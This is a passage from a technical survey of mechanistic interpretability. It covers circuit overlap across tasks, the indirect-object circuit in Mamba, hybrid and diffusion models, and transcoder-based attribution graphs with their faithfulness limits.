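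The unrelated task in BLOOM is a simple check for components that serve many tasks, because agreement is evidence of something particular to IOI only if it exceeds the level found with the unrelated task. The separately trained pair of models had no such control, and the evidence that they share a mechanism comes from the roles of their attention heads and how those heads influence one another.

### Shared parts in different combinations

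Li and Subramani consider a possible reply to their own criticism, that models may learn a set of reusable operations, such as retrieving a word from the context and copying it, and combine them differently for each task. In that case we should expect circuits to overlap, and the shared parts would be worth studying for their own sake. Disabling a computer's memory would stop both a spreadsheet and a chess program, even though they use different procedures.

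Their main experiments can't rule this out, because disabling a whole node removes all its connections at once. Two circuits with the same nodes could still differ in their edges or in the information that travels along them. Franco and colleagues found such differences even between IOI prompts. The neuron results also fit the reply, since two tasks that share an MLP block mostly rely on different neurons within it.

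The evidence is less favourable to a simpler version of the reply, in which each task adds a few parts of its own to a shared core. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani disabled the nodes that only one of the two circuits used. Disabling those for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks, as the simpler version predicts. For the other five tasks, disabling such nodes harmed other tasks about as much as the task that used them, or more. If these tasks combine shared parts in their own ways, most of the difference must lie in the connections between the nodes or in what happens inside them.

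Shared neurons can also be related to success on a task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from six families the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To find the neurons for each format, they swapped plus and minus signs between the clean and corrupted prompts, then kept the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The table gives the median accuracy for each format and its circuit's average overlap with the digit circuit.

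| Format | Accuracy | Overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

These overlaps are small, but two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would overlap by only about 0.005. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian one was not statistically significant. Most models also relied more on the neurons for digits in the sums they got right than in the sums they got wrong.

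At least some of the shared neurons probably contribute to the arithmetic, because neurons that every prompt needs equally would not produce this pattern. When a model hardly used the neurons for digits, it almost always failed, but using them didn't guarantee a right answer. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as its use of these neurons in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether a model uses the same neurons for two formats, but not what those neurons compute.

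## The indirect-object task in Mamba

All the circuits described so far come from transformers, whose attention heads can read information from any earlier token. Mamba, an architecture Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, has no attention heads, so it can't contain name movers or S-inhibition heads like those in GPT-2 Small, but it can still do IOI. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted patching, EAP and ACDC to a Mamba model and partly worked out how it predicts the right name.

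### How Mamba carries information forward

Mamba is a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time. Each layer keeps a running summary of the text so far, called the state, which has a fixed size however long the text is. At the final "to", a transformer can attend to "Mary" directly, whereas Mamba depends on what its layers have kept in their states.

At each token, a layer goes through these steps.

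1. It reads the residual stream and projects it into many parallel channels.
2. A short convolution mixes each channel's value with its values at the few preceding positions.
3. The state-space model (SSM), the recurrent part of the layer, updates the state and reads an output from it.
4. A gate, computed from the current position alone, multiplies this output and can strengthen or suppress it.
5. The layer adds the result to the residual stream.

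For a single channel, the third step is

hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + Dxₜ

where xₜ is the channel's input at position t, hₜ is the state, yₜ is the output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, Bₜ how the new input enters it, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. D passes some of the input straight through. A, B and C all depend on the current input, so a layer can store a name and largely ignore a word such as "the".

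A and B also share a step size, Δₜ. Each entry of Aₜ is exp(−Δₜa), where a is a learned positive number, and Bₜ is proportional to Δₜ. If a is 1 and Δₜ is 0.1, the state keeps about 90% of its old value. If Δₜ is 2 instead, the state keeps about 14% and the new input gets 20 times as much weight as it did at 0.1, so a large Δₜ mostly overwrites the state.

Mamba has no separate MLP blocks. The same layer moves information between positions and transforms it.

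### Adapting the graph and the prompts

Mamba's layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as a transformer's components do, so researchers can still draw an edge from each layer to every later one. To patch the edge from layer i to layer j, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compute

patched input of j = input of j − output of i + corrupted output of i

They apply this to a copy of layer j's input, because changing the residual stream itself would affect all later layers too.

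The model, mamba-370m, has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. It is the smallest Mamba model that does well on IOI, with an accuracy of about 96%. If the nodes are the 48 layers, the embeddings and the final output, there are 1,225 possible edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small. The search takes less compute, but each node is a whole layer, which is much less specific than an attention head. The researchers therefore added places to intervene inside each layer, including the gate's input, each position that the convolution covers, and the SSM's input and state.

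The Mamba study also changed the prompts to use three names instead of two, because the researchers considered the two-name task too simple and found its results misleading. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the second sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is "Lucas". Of the five kinds of corrupted prompt, three replace the answer with a new name and two change which names the second sentence repeats.

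Ordinary EAP adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left out this sum, so each edge has a separate score at every position. Their positional EAP can show that one layer sends another information about the third name but not the first. Its edges still connect layers only at the same position, so they don't show information moving between positions, which happens inside a node. For transformers, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* later added edges across positions by estimating how patching a head's key or value at one token changes the head's output at another.

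### The bottleneck at layer 39

When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched each layer's input at one position at a time, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The same two layers mattered most when they set each layer's output to zero. They could remove about half of the layers, one after another, with little loss of accuracy, and they found similar robustness in GPT-2 Small.

They then looked for the layers that move information between tokens. They fed corrupted values into the convolutions of all 48 layers, which also corrupts the SSMs that follow. They restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every minimal set they found, for every combination of template and corruption, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it evidently matters mostly for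 what it does to each token individually, perhaps like the first MLP block in GPT-2 Small. This search is greedy, like ACDC, and it can't detect the transfer of information that is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts.

In layer 39, information about a name enters the state one token after the name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could cause this delay. Patching the convolution's positions separately showed that the convolution causes it, since the important input at the token after a name comes from one position back. Why the model does this is unknown.

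Because of the delay, the researchers edited the SSM's input in layer 39 at the token after each name. They first recorded this input and averaged it over 50 to 100 examples, separately for each name in each of the five places where a name occurs. To turn "John" into "Mary", they subtracted the average for "John" and added the one for "Mary". The new name then got a higher logit than the original more than 95% of the time. Replacing the input with the new name's average worked less well. The success of adding and subtracting suggests that layer 39 represents names linearly, as directions that combine by addition.

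Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, so an average for "John" as the first name also worked in the third place. They were much less compatible with averages from the last two places, which belong to the second sentence. Layer 39 couldn't create this difference with its convolution alone. The convolution reaches back only two tokens in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code, and the third and fifth names both come right after a name followed by "and". Some earlier layer must therefore mark the later names, though it could be marking either the repetition or the new sentence.

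Layer 39 delivers its result to the final position. Corrupting its output anywhere else had no visible effect on the answer.

### The circuits from EAP and ACDC

For the automated search, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran EAP with integrated gradients and kept the fewest top-ranked edges that gave at least 85% accuracy. They then added edges for the parts inside each layer and ran ACDC on the resulting graph with a very low threshold of 0.0001. The final circuit was 88% accurate on held-out prompts. Accuracy rose because most of the edges that ACDC removed had been hurting performance.

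This circuit had a normalised logit difference of 0.84, on a scale where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. The positional EAP circuit scored 0.877, with an accuracy of 85.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87% faithfulness reported for the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 Small, because that percentage was calculated with a different formula.

ACDC rediscovered the one-position shift without being given it in advance. Positional EAP also singled out layer 39, but its circuit is hard to read as an explanation. Each of the 39 earlier layers could send information to layer 39 at the positions of the five names, which makes 195 possible edges, and the circuit includes 184 of them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call their graphs sparse, but this part is not. Some of the edges are probably unnecessary, since accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8% when the researchers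 removed all of layer 39's outgoing edges except those at the final position.

### Comparison with GPT-2 Small

The table matches the steps of the hand-found transformer circuit with the findings in mamba-370m.

| Step in GPT-2 Small | Closest finding in mamba-370m | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads record a name at the next token | Layer 39's convolution moves each name one token forward | What the shift is for |
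| Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Names in the second sentence have a different representation before layer 39 | Which layers cause this, and whether they respond to repetition |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name | None | Whether any such step exists |
| Name movers copy the remaining name to the output | Layer 39 brings the answer to the final position | How later layers turn it into a prediction |
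| Negative and backup name movers | None | Whether other layers oppose or replace layer 39 |

The circuits in Mamba and GPT-2 Small are most alike in the last step of the main route, where one late part of the network moves the answer to the end of the sentence. GPT-2 Small's previous-token heads and Mamba's convolution are also similar, since both record a name at the token after it. In GPT-2 Small, this record helps the induction heads find the repeated name, but nobody has shown that it helps Mamba do the same.

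The biggest gap is the missing S-inhibition step, which GPT-2 Small uses to choose between the names. Cₜ determines what a Mamba layer reads from its state, similar to how a query determines where an attention head attends, so an equivalent step could act on Cₜ at the final token. Layer 39 could also drop the repeated names from its state as it processes them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for this in the values of Δ but didn't find them informative. The two models share some functional roles, but there is no evidence yet that these roles are connected in the same way.

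### Features and induction in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba with a transformer more directly, using Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The two models are similar in size, were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

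Pythia features and their best matches in Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74. In two control comparisons, the average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining Pythia did. Features also matched at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

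The average partly reflects the number of simple features. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single word, word ending or punctuation mark, which any model trained on this text would need to distinguish. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. These correlations don't show that the models compute anything in the same way, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also traced a circuit.

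They used the induction task, where the model sees A followed by B and must predict B when A appears again. Using path patching on Mamba-130M, they identified the state in layer 17 as important. Corrupting it just before the second A lowered the logit for B by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two As. They describe layer 20 as a weaker contributor and the other layers as mostly irrelevant. However, their measurements also show a drop of about 2 points for layer 12 at the two longest distances, which is more than for layer 20.

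B enters layer 17's state one token late, as the names do in IOI. At the token after B, the convolution combines A and B and writes them into the state together, and the model retrieves B at the second A. In a transformer, previous-token and induction heads carry out the same algorithm, storing each token with the one before it and then looking it up, but the components are different and the pair is stored at B itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is qualitative. They also saw the one-token delay on IOI in Mamba-130M, which supports Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's result in a second model.

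A search in Mamba can also find one of several sets of parts that matter for the same behaviour. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a later version that groups channels into heads with a shared Δ. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected one set of 254 heads that responded selectively to the marker at the start of a text, and a second set of 254 that responded to it most strongly. Only 13 heads were in both sets. Disabling either set damaged the model's predictions far more than disabling random heads did. Disabling either set without the 13 shared heads still damaged predictions of line breaks. For the first few tokens of a text, though, those 13 heads accounted for nearly all of the second set's effect, so the two sets were less independent than their small overlap suggests.

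### Hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids, which keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) concluded that finding information in the prompt depends entirely on the attention layers. In the RecurrentGemma and Jamba hybrids, disabling attention reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect with only 15% of the attention heads.

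Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers are also essential. They gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader, looks up the answer in Qwen3.5-9B. The three recurrent layers just before it determine which key it looks up. When they copied those layers' output at the final position from a prompt about "banana" into one about "ginger", the model gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases.

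Disabling the same three layers left accuracy at 100% because later attention layers compensated. But the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. As with the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, a test that only removed parts and checked the answer would have missed the mechanism.

This division of labour resembles the one between S-inhibition heads and name movers, where one part sets the query and another does the copying. The content gatherers that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium are an even closer match, since they also use a question to direct attention to the right item. The mechanism also transferred between separately trained model families. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding recurrent layers in Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2, with those from Qwen3.5, which uses a different recurrent design. Granite's accuracy recovered to between 92%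 and 94% without any change to either model's weights. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between two lists of parts, although the task is much simpler than IOI.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must first work out "Alice" and then use her name to find "garden". They copied the residual stream's state at the final token from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else. The model should favour the old place if the copied state carried the finished answer, or Alice's new place if it carried only "Alice".

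In all twelve models tested, both transformers and hybrids, an attention layer turned the name into the place. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this step on one task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that mix tokens use attention. Recurrent layers carried the name to this step. But in four of seven hybrids, a recurrent layer after the last attention layer could also retrieve a fact from its own state. Changing that fact multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Retrieval therefore doesn't always depend on attention alone, and the architecture doesn't determine which hybrids have this extra route.

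### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Diffusion language models have the same parts as ordinary language models but produce text differently. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Developers can make one by training an ordinary language model further. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) ran EAP-IG on two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, and on the models they were made from, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B respectively.

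Because blanks are part of a diffusion model's normal input, the researchers kept the blanks and the schedule for filling them identical in the clean and corrupted prompts and changed only the visible words. For each task, they used 500 prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, and they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

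| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 0.088 |
| Greater-Than | 0.290 | 0.054 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 324 of each model's 1,000 IOI edges. Disabling the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of random edges outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that Dream still relies on much of the inherited mechanism. The control is fairly weak, because edges that rank highly in both models are likely to be among the most important in each. The low overlap is also weak evidence of change, since Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.39 between repeated EAP-IG searches of a single Llama model on resampled IOI prompts.

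On Countdown, the average depth of the high-scoring components moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to layer 4.8 in Dream. On IOI, it moved slightly later, from 17.5 to 20.4. Further training seems to have reorganised the components used for Countdown much more than those used for IOI. But even on IOI, Dream's main components were less clearly tied to people's names than Qwen2.5's, so a test for name movers might miss some of what they do. Kong and colleagues caution that 1,000 edges are a sample of the most influential connections and may not form a complete circuit.

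Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The active part of the graph therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and patching an early component can also change it. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model lowered the router's average probability for the top four experts by 54%, so a head can affect the answer by changing which experts run as well as by changing their input. EAP could easily underestimate the first effect, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and the choice of experts changes abruptly.

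## Attribution graphs built on transcoders

ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) usually treat an MLP block as a single node, so they can show that a block matters but not what it computes. Single neurons make smaller nodes, but many respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs take their nodes from a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP block using features that are easier to interpret. Each graph covers one prompt, whereas ACDC and EAP usually look for a circuit that works across a whole task.

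### Training the transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. If x is the input to an MLP block, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which determines what it adds to the output. Training minimises

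‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it. The second penalises total activation, so that only a few features are active on any token. A sparse autoencoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce its own input. Its features describe what a layer's activity contains, while a transcoder's features also describe how the block computes its output from its input.

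The weight of the direct connection between two transcoder features is the same on every prompt. With autoencoder features on either side of an MLP block, researchers have to measure the connection prompt by prompt. They might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence without learning whether English surnames would also activate that later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much the fixed weights reveal by trying to identify features in GPT-2 Small without reading any of the text that activates them. In one case they guessed that a feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the activating text confirmed the guess.

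Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, but each has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k.

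Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. Models often repeat a signal in many layers, which keeps it strong, and using a separate transcoder for each layer requires a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

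Every new model needs its own transcoder before anyone can draw a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, using open-source software they wrote for the purpose.

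### Building the graph

The first step replaces all the MLP blocks with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features. On test prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model gave the same top answer only half the time. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

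To explain a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model that gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

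After the third step, the only nonlinear operation left is the one that decides whether each feature is active. The input to a feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the error terms, and the graph ends at the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w_{s→t} is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input. For two features at the same position with per-layer transcoders, the direct part of this weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector d_s and the target's encoder vector e_t. A route through an attention head contributes

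α × (W_OV d_s) · e_t

where α is the frozen attention weight and W_OV is the matrix that determines how the head transforms what it copies. (These formulas leave out the normalisation factors, which only rescale the result.)

Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (1, 2), and feature B has an encoder vector of (0.3, 0.1). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.5, so the edge from A to B is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If A has an activation of 1 on another prompt, the edge shrinks to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the dot product stays the same. If A is at an earlier token and an attention head copies its decoder vector unchanged to B's token with an attention weight of 0.6, the edge is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.

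Error terms can also contribute to B. If A adds 2, a token adds 0.6 and an error term adds 0.4, B's total input is 3, and 13% of it is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a scrambled request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

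### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M² covers paths of two steps, M³ covers paths of three steps, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 edges.

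A person then looks at the text that activates each remaining feature and the output tokens it promotes, and groups features with the same role into "supernodes". In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers treat them as one node. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

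Grouping is especially important when comparing graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A feature-by-feature comparison could therefore make one mechanism look like several, even within a single model.

### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. *Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by that node's influence on the output. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes.

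Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B promotes the answer. At each step, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, the share of each node's input that doesn't come from an error node. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because input from an error node at any of the three steps can't be traced back to the token. A shorter path with the same error share at each step would have a higher replacement score.

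In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) also use these scores after grouping features, counting only the grouped features as explained. Their program sorts features into groups by how they respond to a few related prompts. The table compares the program's results for one prompt in Gemma 2 2B with those of a grouping made by hand, and gives scores for complete graphs from other studies.

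| Source | Model and method | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, cross-layer, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, per-layer, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B, 21 features grouped by hand | 0.70 | 0.30 |
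| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B, 458 features grouped by program | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Completeness is almost equal in the first two rows, but replacement is much higher for the cross-layer transcoder, as we should expect if its main advantage is shorter paths. The results from Draye and colleagues are higher still, but they come from different models and prompts. Pruning also lowers the scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. On another acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55.

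Birardi and Paulo tested whether their groups affect the model's answer. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and they ran the same question with cities from the other 49 states. For each one, they suppressed the features for its own city, state or capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. The program's groups for Texas changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states, compared with 38 for the hand-made groups and none for random features. The test was lenient because a state counted as a success if any combination of groups worked, and the researchers adjusted the strength when the first attempt failed. The program's groups did far worse on some other questions, with a success rate of 18.9% for the first names of painters.

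### Why high scores are not enough

Neither score measures whether the transcoder's features follow the model's own steps. The error terms measure only how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP blocks' output. A transcoder that matched every output would have no errors and score 1 on both, even if it reached those outputs through different steps from the model's.

Testing the two on unfamiliar inputs helps, but can't establish whether they use the same method. In an online discussion of cross-layer transcoders, Georg Lange gives the example of two models that multiply any pair of numbers correctly. One might use repeated addition and the other the method taught in school. Researchers have to intervene on the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

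Ameisen and colleagues ran several such tests. In one, they disabled every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The graphs' influence scores predicted how these effects ranked by size fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

They also made the same changes inside the original 18-layer model and its local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in activity pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, particularly in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did no better. Predictions over many layers are therefore less reliable than predictions over one or two.

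Single edges are almost certain to pass this kind of test. If one feature's decoder vector points along another feature's encoder vector, increasing the first feature's activation will increase the second's as long as attention stays frozen. A stronger test is whether the effect continues to a third feature and to the output. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues searched for the range of layers where an intervention had the most effect, and often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little.

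The arithmetic results mostly match the graph, but not exactly. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

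### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

The design that lets cross-layer transcoders shorten paths can also remove real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions through a known series of steps. The transcoder replaced the multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate computation.

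The penalty that keeps features sparse encourages this. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues use

λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × a_i)

summed over all features, where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined size of a feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1. Once a feature is strongly active, letting it write to another layer costs very little, while activating a second feature can cost up to λ more.

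For example, suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in layer 5 and "Texas" into "Austin" in layer 10. Per-layer transcoders would need an active feature at both steps, but a cross-layer transcoder could use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" in layer 5 and "Austin" in layer 10. Its outputs would match the model's, but the graph would have no edge from Texas to Austin. If researchers then changed "Texas" to "California" between the two layers, the original model would switch to "Sacramento", while the Dallas feature would keep promoting "Austin".

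Ameisen and colleagues recognise the problem in their Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. A LessWrong post about the Boolean study gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer transcoders also take such shortcuts in real language models, though the researchers were still adding case studies.

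Per-layer transcoders avoid this shortcut, but they can diverge from the model in other ways. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a single layer that computes absolute values, which needs only two neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder can learn a different mechanism even here, so matching every layer's output doesn't guarantee the same computation within the layer.

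### Features that are really neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder features with the MLP neurons they are supposed to improve on, using 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features had nearly the same encoder and decoder vectors as a single neuron. These "neuron features" made up a small part of most dictionaries (each transcoder's full set of features), but about half of all feature activations in late layers.

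Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Of roughly 32,000 features in one transcoder, about 9,800 had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. A feature's absence from a new model's transcoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding mechanism, because the feature might also be absent from a second transcoder for the old model.

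The other features were less faithful to the original block. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP block respond to small changes in their input, and found that neuron features accounted for most of the agreement. They also built a replacement model from the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction to the output. It predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Low reconstruction error evidently does not reliably indicate which parts of a computation matter.

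Transcoders were still much better than neurons at isolating specific concepts such as two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In attribution graphs, some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons when only 10 to 100 nodes were active per token.

### The Greater-Than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a date range with a later year. The manual analysis of the circuit had found that MLP block 10 is important.

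The search started from the output of a single prompt and worked backwards, keeping only the strongest contributions at each step. It scored features in block 10 highly. Earlier features activated these through attention head 9.1, which agrees with the manual analysis.

They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is any two-digit number, and selected the block 10 features whose activation varied most. These features received their strongest input from features in the first MLP block that respond to two-digit numbers. The fixed weights alone gave the same result. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

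Each of the main features responds to years in a certain range and raises the scores of later years. ACDC cannot give an account this specific because it returns block 10 as a single node.

To test it, the researchers kept only the most variable features in block 10 and set the rest to zero, then did the same with the block's neurons. A few transcoder features restored most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally. They found this feature only by investigating the drop, so the better results without it are less impressive. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original block.

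Cross-layer transcoders have also been useful here. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reran Anthropic's method on a known circuit, and Draye and colleagues describe the work as a replication of Greater-Than. The task suits these methods because the MLP blocks largely handle the comparison between years, while attention mostly moves the first year to the end of the sentence.

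### Indirect objects and frozen attention

IOI is much less suitable, because whether the model outputs "Mary" or "John" depends mainly on where the name mover heads attend, and an attribution graph treats attention weights as fixed.

Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6 and "John" a weight of 0.1. Each name has a feature with an activation of 5, and copying one unit of it adds 2 to that name's logit. The edges to the output are 5 × 0.6 × 2 = 6 for "Mary" and 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1 for "John", so the graph correctly shows that the model copies "Mary". If the S-inhibition heads stopped working and the attention weights became 0.35 each, both edges would be 3.5 and the preference for "Mary" would disappear. But the graph treats the attention weights as constants, so it has no edge to them from the S-inhibition heads.

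A graph like this could show the work of three of the seven classes of heads in the hand-found circuit: the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers, which all write to the output. The other four classes act mostly through the name movers' attention, so pruning would probably remove the features that carry their signals. The completeness and replacement scores wouldn't reveal the omission, because frozen attention creates no error nodes.

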